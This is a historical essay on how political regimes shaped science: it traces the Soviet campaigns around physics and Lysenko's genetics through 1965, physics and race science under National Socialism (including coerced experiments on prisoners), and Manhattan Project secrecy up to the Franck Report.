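Soviet physicists have long told a more dramatic story. Lavrentii Beria, who supervised the nuclear project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether physicists should give up relativity and quantum mechanics as idealist. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both, and Stalin called off the meeting. In some versions, Kurchatov warned Stalin directly.

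The historian David Holloway accepts the story in his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). According to The American Spectator's 1995 review of the book, Stalin told Beria, "Leave them in peace". Borinskaya and colleagues also hold that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the physics session. Time magazine gave a similar explanation within months of the August session, reporting that physicists had until recently been left alone because the Soviet Union needed them for the bomb.

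Kojevnikov, who worked through the party and Academy archives, found no document supporting the story. He gives three further reasons for doubt. Nobody could safely argue, even unofficially, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov did not yet have the standing to intervene, since his first bomb exploded only in August 1949. And the Secretariat made the final decision, with no sign that Beria or Stalin played a part.

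The first two reasons are weaker than the third. Beria could have said things to Stalin that a physicist could not, and a private conversation might not have left a record. But the documents that do exist describe a routine postponement because of poor preparation, nearly three weeks after the meeting should have opened. Also, in the story Kurchatov rescues two theories that the draft resolution did not condemn.

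The bomb probably did protect physicists in a more limited way. Throughout the committee's sessions, the accusers left alone everyone who worked on the nuclear project. The accusers could have realized that attacking these people was dangerous without any order from Stalin.

Kojevnikov attributes the cancellation to a quiet intrigue. Vavilov apparently managed to attend the Secretariat's discussion of Shepilov's note because he had another item to present, a proposal to make Aleksandr Topchiev, the chairman of the organising committee, a full member of the Academy. Another historian, Vladimir Esakov, suggests that Vavilov gave Topchiev a senior post in the Academy in return for the cancellation. The timing fits, but the evidence for a bargain is circumstantial. Other historians propose that the authorities worried about secrecy, or that the academicians had begun to win the argument in the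 committee's last sessions. Kojevnikov and the historian Gennadii Gorelik were still discussing in print in 1999 what had saved physics.

The attackers in physics also wanted something different from those in biology. Lysenko had a rival theory, and once he controlled appointments, geneticists could no longer teach genetics. The university physicists mainly wanted the academicians' posts and money. If they had won in 1949, the result would have been unjust and probably harmful, but physicists would not have had to stop using quantum mechanics.

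The campaign still harmed physicists. The main philosophy journal, under new editors, declared Markov's article wrong, and in 1950 Ioffe gave up the directorship of his Leningrad institute. Kojevnikov links this to the government's antisemitic turn. The pressure also reached chemistry. Pechenkin (2024) notes in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* that physicists and chemists took part in the campaign alongside philosophers.

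### Sergei Vavilov's submission

Vavilov had less freedom to act in biology. In December 1945 he had refused to recommend Lysenko for the Academy's governing Presidium, and later had backed a second genetics institute outside Lysenko's control. After the August session he publicly repented of that support. He praised Michurinist biology when he had to, but avoided mentioning Lysenko by name. He limited dismissals in the Academy by complying.

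Vavilov was also useful to the regime. In October 1947, when the Academy set up a "court of honour" to punish unpatriotic conduct, he told its members that it was unpatriotic to give valuable scientific information to a possible enemy. Kojevnikov counts this among Vavilov's most shameful speeches. Vavilov died in 1951, still in full official favour, before it was clear whether his compromise had been worthwhile.

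In *"De-Stalinization" of Soviet Science and the Academy of Sciences*, Ichikawa cites Krementsov's finding that a few research institutes continued conventional genetic research on a small scale after 1948.

### The party begins to listen, 1950 to 1953

Stalin gave Lysenko's critics an opening in 1950, when he wrote in his articles on linguistics that science cannot prosper "without the conflict of opinions and the freedom of criticism". He had not withdrawn his support from Lysenko, but biologists could now quote him. Complaints about Lysenko reached the Central Committee, and officials collected many of them for a meeting of the Secretariat in August 1952.

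Later that year the Soviet botanical journal *Botanicheskii zhurnal* published two articles against Lysenko's theory that one species could suddenly give rise to another. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Stalin permitted the criticism. Nikolai Turbin, who wrote one of the articles, was an unlikely critic because he had taken over the genetics department at Leningrad State University in 1948, after the authorities dismissed the geneticist Mikhail Lobashev.

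Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, uses such evidence to revise the usual picture of Stalinist science. He argues that in Stalin's last years Soviet ideology was moving from *partiinost'*, or party-mindedness, to *nauchnost'*, or scientific truthfulness, and that Central Committee officials criticised Lysenko harshly as part of this change. Later in the 1950s the trend grew stronger in nearly every field outside agricultural science. Lysenko kept his hold there because Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin died in March 1953, tried to restore the importance of party-mindedness. In Pollock's account, Lysenko's last decade of influence owed more to Khrushchev than to the Stalinist system.

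The collected letters and the 1952 articles support Pollock's argument. The fall of Isaak Prezent, Lysenko's philosopher, is less useful evidence. Prezent lost all his posts in 1951 and the party expelled him. Borinskaya and colleagues take this as a sign that Lysenko was next, but Pollock thinks it more likely that Prezent, who was Jewish, was a victim of the campaign against cosmopolitans.

Pollock's argument also has a limit, because in 1952 a biologist could attack Lysenko's theory of species but the ban on teaching genetics remained. The party was allowing more scientific criticism but kept the power to decide how much. The historian Yuri Slezkine, whom Pollock quotes, makes a similar point about the linguistics articles, in which Stalin remained infallible but now claimed that his decisions depended on disputes among scholars.

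The Academy's leaders began to test the new limits eight days after Stalin's death, when the Presidium shelved a planned volume on dialectical materialism and modern science. The biologist Grigorii Khrushchov had denounced the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin after the August session to protect himself. In March 1953 he proposed a reassessment of Aleksei Severtsov, an evolutionary biologist who had died in 1936 and whom Lysenko's followers had condemned for idealism. In May the Presidium cleared Severtsov's name and blamed the error on a single philosopher. Ichikawa calls this the first counterattack on Lysenko's followers in the Presidium after Stalin's death.

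In January 1955 Khrushchov proposed an edition of Nikolai Vavilov's selected works, and nobody in the Presidium commented. Vavilov's colleagues were preparing to publish him while he was still officially a convicted enemy of the state. The Supreme Court cleared him that August.

### The letter of 1955

Three biologists, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Dmitrii Lebedev and Iurii Olenov, then wrote to the party's Presidium, as the Politburo was called at the time, asking it to end Lysenko's domination of biology. The letter, dated 11 October 1955, had 94 signatures, 70 from biologists and 24 from people in other fields, mainly physics. Another 203 people, most of them biologists, signed in February 1956. The total of 297 is why it is usually called "the letter of the three hundred", although Borinskaya and colleagues put the number above 300.

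The party could not easily dismiss the people who signed from outside biology. They included Tamm, Landau and Vitalii Ginzburg, who all later won the Nobel Prize in physics; Iulii Khariton and Iakov Zel'dovich from the nuclear weapons programme; and Mstislav Keldysh from the space programme. Their work on weapons had made them more valuable to the state than any biologist. Personal contacts also helped the campaign. The mathematician Aleksei Liapunov invited Dubinin and other biologists to a private study circle he ran for his two daughters, who wanted to study biology. He became convinced that Soviet science as a whole needed to be rid of Lysenko's monopoly, and joined the campaign.

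Historians disagree about what the letter achieved. Borinskaya and colleagues write that the authorities conceded and that Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL. Ichikawa thinks the letter had little effect, and notes that the public did not learn of it until the late 1980s. Both views have support, because Lysenko lost the presidency, his most visible office, soon afterwards in 1956, but he became Khrushchev's personal adviser on agriculture, kept his Institute of Genetics in the Academy, and was still dangerous to criticise.

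In October 1956, five leading physicists tried a different kind of pressure. Aleksandr Nesmeianov was running unopposed for a second term as president of the Academy. Tamm, Kapitsa, Lev Artsimovich, Mikhail Leontovich and Grigorii Landsberg asked their division to postpone the election because Nesmeianov had not improved the state of biology and Dubinin still had no institute. The division nominated Nesmeianov by only 18 to 16 and supported the delay by 22 to 12. The Academy's Presidium refused the delay and Nesmeianov was re-elected, but he now knew how strongly some of the Academy's most powerful members felt about genetics.

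### Radiation and the shelter of other institutes

The physicists also had a practical argument. Hydrogen bomb tests had made the effects of radiation on living things a military and diplomatic question, and nobody could study inherited damage properly while denying that genes exist. At a conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955, the Soviet delegates realised how much smaller their nuclear research was than that of the United States and Britain. In June 1956 the Academy decided to set up a laboratory of radiation genetics in its Institute of Biophysics, and Dubinin became its head. Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, invited Iosif Rapoport to join his Institute of Chemical Physics. Of those who defended genetics in 1948, only Rapoport never recanted.

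It helped that Lysenko ran neither institute. Radiation research also had a purpose that a minister could understand. Kapitsa made this argument in the Presidium in March 1957, saying that "the future war would be decided by biologists, by no one else". A month later the Academy founded an institute for radiation and physical-chemical biology under the biochemist Vladimir Engel'gardt. It did not start work for more than a year, partly because it lacked premises, and sanitary inspectors kept closing biological laboratories that handled isotopes without proper protection.

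A larger opportunity came in Siberia, where the mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who had signed the letter in its second round, was building a new branch of the Academy near Novosibirsk. In June 1957 the Academy decided to create an Institute of Cytology and Genetics there, with Dubinin as director and free to choose its staff and research topics. Khrushchev had openly taken Lysenko's side that spring. Ichikawa, in *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, attributes the institute's approval at such a time to the independence of the Academy, and of the Siberian branch within it, and to the military need for radiation research. Dubinin used that need to plan much more than a radiation laboratory, and by December 1958 his plans covered 23 laboratories, including ones for plant breeding, cancer and viruses.

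Lysenko objected to the new work from the start. In April 1957 he wrote to Nesmeianov that outsiders were doing isotope research that belonged in his own institute. In January 1959, after he appealed to Khrushchev, the Central Committee sent a commission to Novosibirsk. Its members included Mikhail Ol'shanskii, who later became minister of agriculture, and Nikolai Nuzhdin, Lysenko's closest ally in the Academy.

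The visitors supported a monopoly elsewhere, but in Novosibirsk they asked for pluralism, saying that biology had two schools and Dubinin's institute represented only one. Lavrent'ev replied that he had no room yet for the other. When Ol'shanskii called the institute's methods incorrect, Lavrent'ev asked whether there might be more than one way to get more sugar from sugar beet. Ol'shanskii conceded that he didn't reject any method that brought benefits. The commission left after asking for quicker practical results, and the institute stayed open.

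Dubinin was less secure. Khrushchev condemned him by name before the Central Committee in the summer of 1959, and the Academy could not protect him. He lost the directorship soon afterwards. The geneticist Dmitrii Beliaev took over and continued the research at the institute, which the Academy was able to protect.

### The vote of 1964 and the end of Lysenko's protection

Teaching recovered more slowly than research. Leningrad State University rehired some of the biologists it had dismissed, and the geneticist Mikhail Navashin began lecturing there in 1955. In 1963 his successor, Lobashev, published the first genetics textbook since the August session. Schools and most universities still taught Lysenko's doctrine.

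In June 1964 the Academy's general assembly considered Nuzhdin for full membership. The biologists' division had approved him, and the assembly usually followed such recommendations. But members voted by secret ballot, so officials could not tell who had opposed a candidate. Engel'gardt, Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against him. Sakharov held Nuzhdin and Lysenko responsible for the backwardness of Soviet biology and for the persecution of scientists. The assembly rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority.

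The vote denied one man a title, and Lysenko kept his posts, but Khrushchev took it seriously. On 11 July, according to a document that Pollock cites, he threatened to break up the Academy and send it to the devil. He might have carried out the threat, because the Academy's independence had always depended on the government's tolerance, but the party removed him in October.

Lysenko's protection ended with Khrushchev's rule. In 1965 Lysenko lost control of the Institute of Genetics, and the Academy sent a commission to inspect the farm outside Moscow where he had been crossing dairy cows with Jersey bulls. He said the crosses would produce herds with richer milk. The commission found that the farm's own records did not support his claims, and the Academy published the findings.

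Such an inspection had been technically possible for decades. Four specialists had asked for proper tests of vernalization in 1929, and Lysenko's later methods were no harder to check. The obstacle was political, and only a change of leader removed it. The same change let genetics return to general teaching. Scientists had already made substantial gains under Khrushchev, including the new laboratories, the Novosibirsk institute and the Leningrad course. These gains probably explain why the field could recover so quickly after 1964, when it needed teachers and researchers who had kept up with modern genetics.

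Most of Lysenko's followers kept their jobs. They still led VASKhNIL and ran departments in agricultural colleges and even several universities, where they trained new supporters. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. An unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. When people investigated the history of the session, the authorities prosecuted them or drove them out of the country.

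## Physics and race science under the Nazi state, 1933 to 1945

The Nazi government seldom ruled on which scientific theory was correct, as the Soviet party eventually did with heredity. Walker, in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context*, finds no deliberate or coordinated attempt by the Nazi leaders to control or alter science, which most of them did not consider a priority. Even so, physicists lost many colleagues to racial laws after 1933 and had to defend their theories against a faction in their own profession that had friends in the party. Researchers in human heredity, by contrast, gained money, influence and, during the war, access to prisoners.

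### The dismissals of 1933

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 7 April his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which removed political opponents and anyone with a Jewish grandparent from state employment. Most scientists outside industry were civil servants, so the law affected universities throughout the country. Jewish professors who had fought at the front in the First World War were exempt until 1935.

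The losses varied by field because some fields had more Jewish scholars than others. Deichmann (2020), in *Science and political ideology*, puts them at about a third in biochemistry and mathematics, 25% in chemistry and 8% in biology. She has no clear figure for physics, but in an earlier interview with the Minnesota Daily she estimated that between 16% and 25% of physicists had emigrated. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) cites a finding that German universities dismissed 15% of their physicists, whose work had received 64% of all citations to German physics.

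Physics Today also traced 129 displaced physicists from a list that an émigré organisation discreetly circulated in 1936 to help them find work. Thirty-six went first to Britain and 30 to the United States, and many later worked on the Allied atomic bomb. The list included Albert Einstein, Max Born, James Franck, Lise Meitner and Hans Bethe.

Few of their colleagues protested. Deichmann gives three reasons: civil servants were used to obeying the law, younger scientists benefited from the vacancies, and many of the younger scientists were antisemitic. Students were often more aggressive than the professors and campaigned against Jewish teachers whom the law still allowed to stay.

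Those who did resign achieved little. In *Scientists under Hitler* (1977), the historian Alan Beyerchen compared Born, who left quietly, with Franck, who resigned publicly in protest. Walker concludes that neither way of leaving had any effect, because competent physicists were ready to take the vacant posts. The ministry moved one of them, Richard Becker, from Berlin to Göttingen against his will, but he still taught there. Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg tried to rebuild their departments by looking for good physicists whom the regime would accept as "Aryan", but in doing so they appeared to accept the policy that had emptied those departments.

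Historians disagree about how much damage the dismissals did. Heim, Sachse and Walker, in *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*, say that the expulsions did not help German science but did not cripple it either, since many of the replacements were also good. Deichmann thinks the expulsions harmed science more than any doctrine the Nazis tried to impose. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of the dismissals and wartime bombing on the output of science departments. He found that losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. His evidence favours Deichmann, although it is compatible with the narrower point that German laboratories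 went on doing competent work.

### Lenard, Stark and "German Physics"

In 1924, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize for experimental physics, published a joint article supporting Hitler. They believed that a scientist's race shaped his science. In their view, German physicists worked practically and could picture what they described, whereas the abstract mathematics of relativity and quantum theory came from a Jewish way of thinking. They called their alternative *Deutsche Physik*, "German Physics", and historians also call it Aryan physics. Lenard also had a personal grievance against Einstein, who won his Nobel Prize for explaining an effect that Lenard had studied. Lenard felt that Einstein had stolen his discovery, according to science writer Philip Ball's *Science and Ideology: The Case of Physics in Nazi Germany* (2017).

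The new government rewarded Stark by making him president of the Reich Physical-Technical Institute, a leading state laboratory, and of the German Research Foundation, the main source of grants. He also wanted to control university appointments, the journals and the German Physical Society. In September 1933 he told the society's meeting in Würzburg that his institute would become the central executive body for German physics.

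Max von Laue, another Nobel laureate, had spoken before Stark and told the story of Galileo's persecution by the Church in a way that invited comparison with the campaign against Einstein. The society chose an industrial physicist, Karl Mey, as its president instead of Stark. Laue later kept Stark out of the Prussian Academy of Sciences too. Hoffmann and Walker (2004) point out in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* that nobody disciplined Laue for either act.

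Stark soon quarrelled with other powerful Nazis. He had to give up the Research Foundation in 1936 and retire from the institute in 1939. Walker believes Stark could have changed the kind of physics Germans did if he had controlled both grants and publications. But most journals stayed remarkably free of political influence. Physicists kept publishing on relativity and citing Einstein, while Stark's allies made their ideological attacks in a journal of their own.

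### The attack on Heisenberg

Stark could still threaten individuals. Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had refused to attend a rally of Nazi teachers in November 1933. The following year he defended relativity at a scientific meeting, mentioning Einstein by name, and received an official reprimand for it. On 15 July 1937 *Das Schwarze Korps*, the weekly paper of the SS, attacked him and others as "White Jews", meaning people of non-Jewish descent who thought like Jews. The same issue included an article by Stark. The label was dangerous because it encouraged readers to treat Heisenberg as they treated Jews.

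According to Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics*, Heisenberg appealed by letter to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, asking whether the government shared Stark's view of him and offering to resign if it did. His mother knew Himmler's mother and passed on the letter. Himmler ordered an investigation. The secret police and the SS bugged Heisenberg's house, placed spies in his classes and questioned him several times. Their report described him as an apolitical scientist and a good patriot who was basically well disposed towards National Socialism.

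Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, wrote to Himmler in support of Heisenberg on 12 July 1938. He made his case partly in the regime's own terms. He welcomed the disappearance of work by "inferior" Jewish researchers and called Einstein insufferable as a person, but argued that his physics was first class and that later discoveries depended on it.

Nine days later Himmler wrote to Heisenberg that he disapproved of the article and had forbidden further attacks. He also advised Heisenberg not to mention Einstein in future. On the same day he told his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, that Germany could not afford to lose or silence a fairly young man who could train a new generation. Himmler's decision therefore rested on Heisenberg's usefulness as well as his loyalty, not on a judgement that relativity was correct.

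### The Munich chair and the movement's decline

Heisenberg's good standing with Himmler did not win him the post he wanted. Arnold Sommerfeld, who had taught him and many other leading theorists, was due to retire from the University of Munich in 1935, and the faculty hoped Heisenberg would succeed him. According to Beyerchen, the party's league of university lecturers and the "German Physics" group opposed the choice for years. The movement had its greatest success in December 1939, when the chair went to Wilhelm Müller, a specialist in mechanics with no record in theoretical physics.

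A year later the movement was losing influence. In November 1940 Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist and party member, helped arrange a debate in Munich between the movement and the defenders of modern physics. Beyerchen reports that the two sides agreed that theoretical physics was a necessary part of physics, that the experimental facts behind special relativity were well established, and that quantum mechanics was the only known way to describe atomic processes quantitatively. In return, the defenders conceded that four-dimensional space-time was just a mathematical aid, and they rejected any link between relativity and philosophical relativism. Deichmann dates the party's official restoration of theoretical physics to 1940.

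The physicists then looked for stronger patrons. In 1940 the German Physical Society chose Carl Ramsauer, a physicist at the electrical company AEG, as its president, and he made Finkelnburg his deputy. In 1942 Ramsauer sent the minister of education a long memorandum intended mainly for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that German physics had fallen behind American physics. He blamed a lack of money, the neglect of theory, appointments that ignored merit, and the declining appeal of academic careers, but did not list the dismissals of 1933 among the causes.

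The memorandum brought no official reaction, according to the society's own statement (DPG 2006). The society had not previously tried to influence science policy directly, and from then on it served the Nazi state loyally, if not always enthusiastically. Abraham Esau and then Walther Gerlach coordinated wartime physics for the Reich Research Council and became far more influential than Stark had been.

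Military need explains only part of the movement's failure. Stark failed to win control of the society in 1933 and lost control of the Research Foundation in 1936, mainly because he had as many enemies as friends among the Nazi elite. Müller's appointment in 1939 shows that the outbreak of war did not immediately help the theorists. Walker's explanation, which covers more of the evidence, is that many authorities competed below Hitler, each with money and favours to give. When Stark found a patron, the physicists he threatened had to find patrons of their own, and rearmament gave them something to offer. Philip Ball argues more generally that all but the most fanatical regimes will give up ideological goals for practical ones.

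### What the physicists gave up

The theory survived, but the physicists did not get their dismissed colleagues back and later gave up others. The German Physical Society kept its remaining Jewish members until 1938, years after the organisations of chemists, engineers and mathematicians had expelled theirs. It acted under pressure from the education ministry and from some of its younger members, who belonged to the party but not to Stark's movement. After the pogrom of November 1938, its president, the Dutch physicist Peter Debye, asked the remaining Jewish members to resign, writing that their membership could "no longer be sustained".

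The society also took the regime's views into account when awarding its highest honor, the Planck Medal. Born was an obvious candidate, but the society did not consider him because he had emigrated and was Jewish under the racial laws. It gave the medal to Erwin Schrödinger in 1937 only after the ministry raised no objection. In 1938 the ministry would accept the French physicist Louis de Broglie but not the Italian Enrico Fermi, whose wife was Jewish. Heisenberg recommended Pascual Jordan, an enthusiastic Nazi who had done important work on quantum mechanics.

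Physicists sometimes defended Einstein's theory by disowning him. In his memorandum, Ramsauer called the "struggle against the Jew Einstein" justified and objected only that it had spread to all of modern theoretical physics. In a 1943 article in a Nazi periodical, Heisenberg acknowledged Einstein's discoveries but suggested that others would have made them anyway.

After the war Ramsauer republished his memorandum without telling readers that he had cut this language and its references to the military. Heisenberg presented his accommodation as the only form of active opposition that could have worked. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch Jewish physicist who had moved to the United States, replied that the German physicists had been largely silent about the morality of the regime. Much of the older story of resistance came from people who had reason to make their own part in it look better, so letters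 and minutes written at the time deserve more weight. Those documents show one clear act of defiance, Laue's in 1933, and a more cautious one in 1935, when Planck held a memorial service for the Jewish chemist Fritz Haber, who had resigned when the government ordered him to dismiss his Jewish staff. The education ministry told professors to stay away, and most did, though some sent their wives. Planck and his colleagues insisted that they were not criticising the government.

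### Biologists had less to fear

The dismissals hit biology less hard than physics. Borinskaya and colleagues claim that the Soviet authorities persecuted more researchers at Nikolai Vavilov's plant institute alone than the Nazis did biologists in all of Germany. Their German figures, two biologists murdered and 39 dismissed, come from a 1994 chapter by Deichmann and the geneticist Benno Müller-Hill. At Vavilov's institute they count at least 22 researchers who died or went to prison or exile, plus more than 26 who were dismissed, and they say their list is far from complete.

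Deichmann's book *Biologists under Hitler* gives a slightly higher German figure. According to a 1996 H-Net review, she found that 45 of the 337 biologists active in 1933, or 13%, lost their posts. Her later figure of 8% covers zoology, botany and non-human genetics. The comparison is then at least 48 people against about 45, so the claim is correct by a narrow margin, though it is much clearer for deaths.

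But the result depends on who counts as a biologist. Deichmann studied a limited group of academic researchers and treated biochemistry, which lost a third of its people, as a separate field. Including biochemists would probably reverse the result for dismissals. The German law also selected people for dismissal mainly by ancestry, whereas Lysenko's allies removed Vavilov's staff for their connection with him and his science. A German biologist with the required ancestry and no record of political opposition could usually stay and continue in genetics.

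Funding for the biologists who stayed rose dramatically and depended largely on scientific quality, not on Nazi ideology, according to Times Higher Education's *Unseeded players* (1996), another review of Deichmann's book. Just over half of them joined the Nazi party, although their profession did not require it. During the war, some described basic research as essential to the war effort to get money and materials. The botanist Ernst Lehmann tried and failed to found an "Aryan biology" on the model of Lenard and Stark.

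Some biologists gave their work a political meaning without pressure from officials. The entomologist Karl Friederichs had argued since the 1920s that the species in a habitat form a self-regulating whole, like an organism. In 1937 he declared that "ecology is the doctrine of blood and soil". "Blood and soil" was a Nazi slogan that tied the German race to its land. Konrad Lorenz, later a Nobel laureate for his work on animal behaviour, belonged to the party's Office of Racial Policy and in the early 1940s called for a scientific race policy to eradicate "inferior" people. Deichmann attributes such statements partly to opportunism and partly to belief.

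### Experts for the racial laws

Research on human heredity had practical uses for the Nazi state from the beginning. Its main centre was the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics, which opened in Berlin in 1927. The institute was part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, founded in 1911 with public and private money to run research institutes outside the universities. The anthropologist Eugen Fischer directed the institute until 1942, when Otmar von Verschuer, a specialist in twin research, succeeded him.

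In July 1933 the government passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom doctors considered hereditarily ill. Special courts made up of a judge and doctors decided each case. The institute's researchers trained judges for these courts and wrote expert reports for sterilisation cases. They also trained SS doctors. Historians usually estimate that the authorities sterilised about 400,000 people under the law.

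Other reports dealt with ancestry. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 made a person's rights depend on whether the state classed their grandparents as Jewish. When a person's parentage was in doubt, an anthropologist could give an opinion, and Deichmann notes that many of these opinions rested only on photographs of possible fathers. She also cites research showing that anthropologists did not write about a Jewish or "Aryan" race in their scientific publications. They were thus willing to certify to officials that people belonged to a group that their own scientific work did not describe as a race.

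Historians disagree about how far science was responsible for these policies. Deichmann accepts that sterilisation had a basis in the genetics of the time, and other countries, including the United States, had similar laws. But she denies that Nazi antisemitism came from science. Party ideologues drew it mainly from older nationalist movements and held several incompatible ideas of race, none of which became binding on scientists. On her account, scientists made the racial state's decisions easier to carry out and gave them respectability, but did not create that state.

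### Research on prisoners and patients

The war removed most of the remaining limits. Psychiatrists selected patients for the killing programme that the regime called "euthanasia". Heim and colleagues report that the society's institutes for anthropology, brain research and psychiatry were directly involved in sterilisation, these killings or experiments on people. Other medical researchers experimented on concentration camp prisoners, often fatally, to develop treatments and vaccines for soldiers.

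*The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues, 2016) documented at least 15,750 victims. The number of experiments rose rapidly from 1942, peaked in 1943 and stayed high until the end of the war. More victims survived than died, but many survivors had severe injuries. Poles were the largest national group. Some institutions kept victims' body parts for research and teaching after 1945.

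The best-known case began with a respectable method that became standard throughout the world. Verschuer compared identical twins, who inherit the same genes, with fraternal twins, who are no more genetically alike than ordinary siblings. If identical twins resemble each other more closely in some trait, heredity probably contributes to it. The method requires a lot of medical information about many pairs of twins, which researchers normally have to collect with the cooperation of families.

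Josef Mengele, a pupil of Verschuer, studied the inheritance of cleft lips and palates before the war (Suwa, 2024, *History of Eugenics in Otorhinolaryngology*). As an SS doctor at Auschwitz, he had unrestricted access to prisoners, including twins. He took blood from children and studied people whose two eyes differed in colour. When one sick twin died, he killed the other to compare their tissues, according to *Twin research in Germany*. The Reich Research Council approved his twin research, and the German Research Foundation paid for it.

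In 1943 Verschuer, a leading geneticist, began a project that used blood samples from Auschwitz. Müller-Hill concluded that Mengele had deliberately infected prisoners with tuberculosis to find out whether resistance differed by race. A later reconstruction from other documents suggests that Verschuer was looking for a blood test for race, which would not have required infecting anyone. In both versions, he obtained his material from prisoners who could not refuse. Verschuer later said he had known nothing about the murders. He held a chair of genetics in Münster until 1965.

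### Scientists and the state as resources for each other

Historians once tended to describe German scientists as having protected their work from a hostile regime. In her 1993 history of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Kristie Macrakis credited the society with accommodation and "passive opposition". Its successor, the Max Planck Society, resisted a critical inquiry for decades. In 1986 it refused to take joint responsibility for a plaque naming Fischer, Verschuer and Mengele at the former anthropology institute. It appointed a historical commission in 1997, and in 2001 its president apologised to survivors of the twin experiments.

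The commission's research led to a much harsher judgement. Heim and colleagues write that the society defended its autonomy as any institution would, successfully advanced its aims and prospered under Hitler. They adopt the historian Mitchell Ash's description of science and politics as "resources for each other". The state had money, posts, legal power and, during the war, people under its control. Scientists had the prestige of German research, as well as expertise that the state could use in courts and weapons laboratories.

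In human genetics this exchange made both sides more extreme. Weiss, in *Humangenetik und Politik als wechselseitige Ressourcen*, argues that politics changed research practice at the anthropology institute and that the research helped the state carry out its racial programme. Hans-Walter Schmuhl's history of the institute, which Weiss (2010) calls perhaps the most significant study from the society's inquiry, describes how its researchers crossed one ethical boundary after another. Robert Proctor's *Racial Hygiene* (1988) reached a similar conclusion about the wider medical profession, showing that doctors and medical scientists helped design and run Nazi racial policy.

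The government did coerce scientists. It dismissed people, banned attendance at Haber's memorial and could have destroyed Heisenberg. But coercion does not explain why researchers asked for grants to study prisoners, or why biologists put Nazi slogans in their articles. Müller-Hill's account of the human geneticists fits the evidence better. He argues that they had to support the regime's antisemitism if they wanted posts and ample funding, and that they did so. Researchers could avoid this pressure by accepting more modest careers.

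In physics, this exchange weakened the official doctrine, because officers and industrialists wanted equipment that worked and "German Physics" could not supply it. In human heredity, a sterilisation court or a race office wanted an opinion it could act on, and it could act on a wrong one as easily as a right one, since no weapon would fail and expose the error. This difference is an inference from the two histories, but it would explain why practical demands corrected the regime's physics and not its race science. The victims' welfare had no place in either calculation. Rearmament also turned Haber's old institute towards chemical weapons and did nothing for the physicists the government had dismissed.

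No authority in Nazi Germany succeeded in deciding which theories physicists could use, so physics was not captured in the sense that Soviet genetics was. Research on human heredity also fits the definition of capture poorly, because officials seldom needed to overrule the researchers. Many of them had supported eugenics before 1933 and were willing to apply it on the state's terms.

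## The Manhattan Project and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1942 to 1954

The United States built the atomic bomb with the same physics that Stark's movement had attacked, and with the help of physicists whom Germany had driven out. No American official asked them to give up relativity or quantum mechanics. The government controlled what they worked on, whom they could tell about it, and how the state used the results. The Soviet party, by contrast, had controlled what geneticists could conclude and teach. An elected government has a much better claim to control the uses and secrecy of weapons research than to control what scientists conclude. But officials can abuse that control too, for instance by punishing a scientist for advice they asked him to give.

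### Secrecy and divided knowledge

Physicists themselves began the secrecy around nuclear fission research. In 1940, at the urging of the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, American physicists agreed to withhold fission papers that might help Germany, whose own uranium project never came close to a bomb. The US Army took over the American bomb work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and General Leslie Groves soon became its head. He insisted on compartmentalisation, so each person learned only what their job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the bomb was designed, persuaded Groves to accept freer discussion among the scientists there.

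The Army also watched its scientists. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, later testified about Oppenheimer: "We opened his mail. We did all sorts of nasty things" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). These controls left physicists free to reach their own results but made it hard for them to discuss what the bomb would do to the world, because few of them knew the whole plan and those who did could not speak publicly.

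### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who oversaw the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, briefed its staff the next day. James Franck, who had resigned his professorship in Germany in protest in 1933, then formed a committee of seven, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg.

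Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report*, finished on 11 June, that other countries could have nuclear bombs within ten years. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that any international agreement needed. They wanted the United States to show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island first, and asked the government to treat its use as "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). In the preamble, they wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy, but felt obliged to speak because so few people knew of the danger.

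Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, probably never read it. The Interim Committee's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, did consider a demonstration. On 16 June this Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But the panel could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Its members added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

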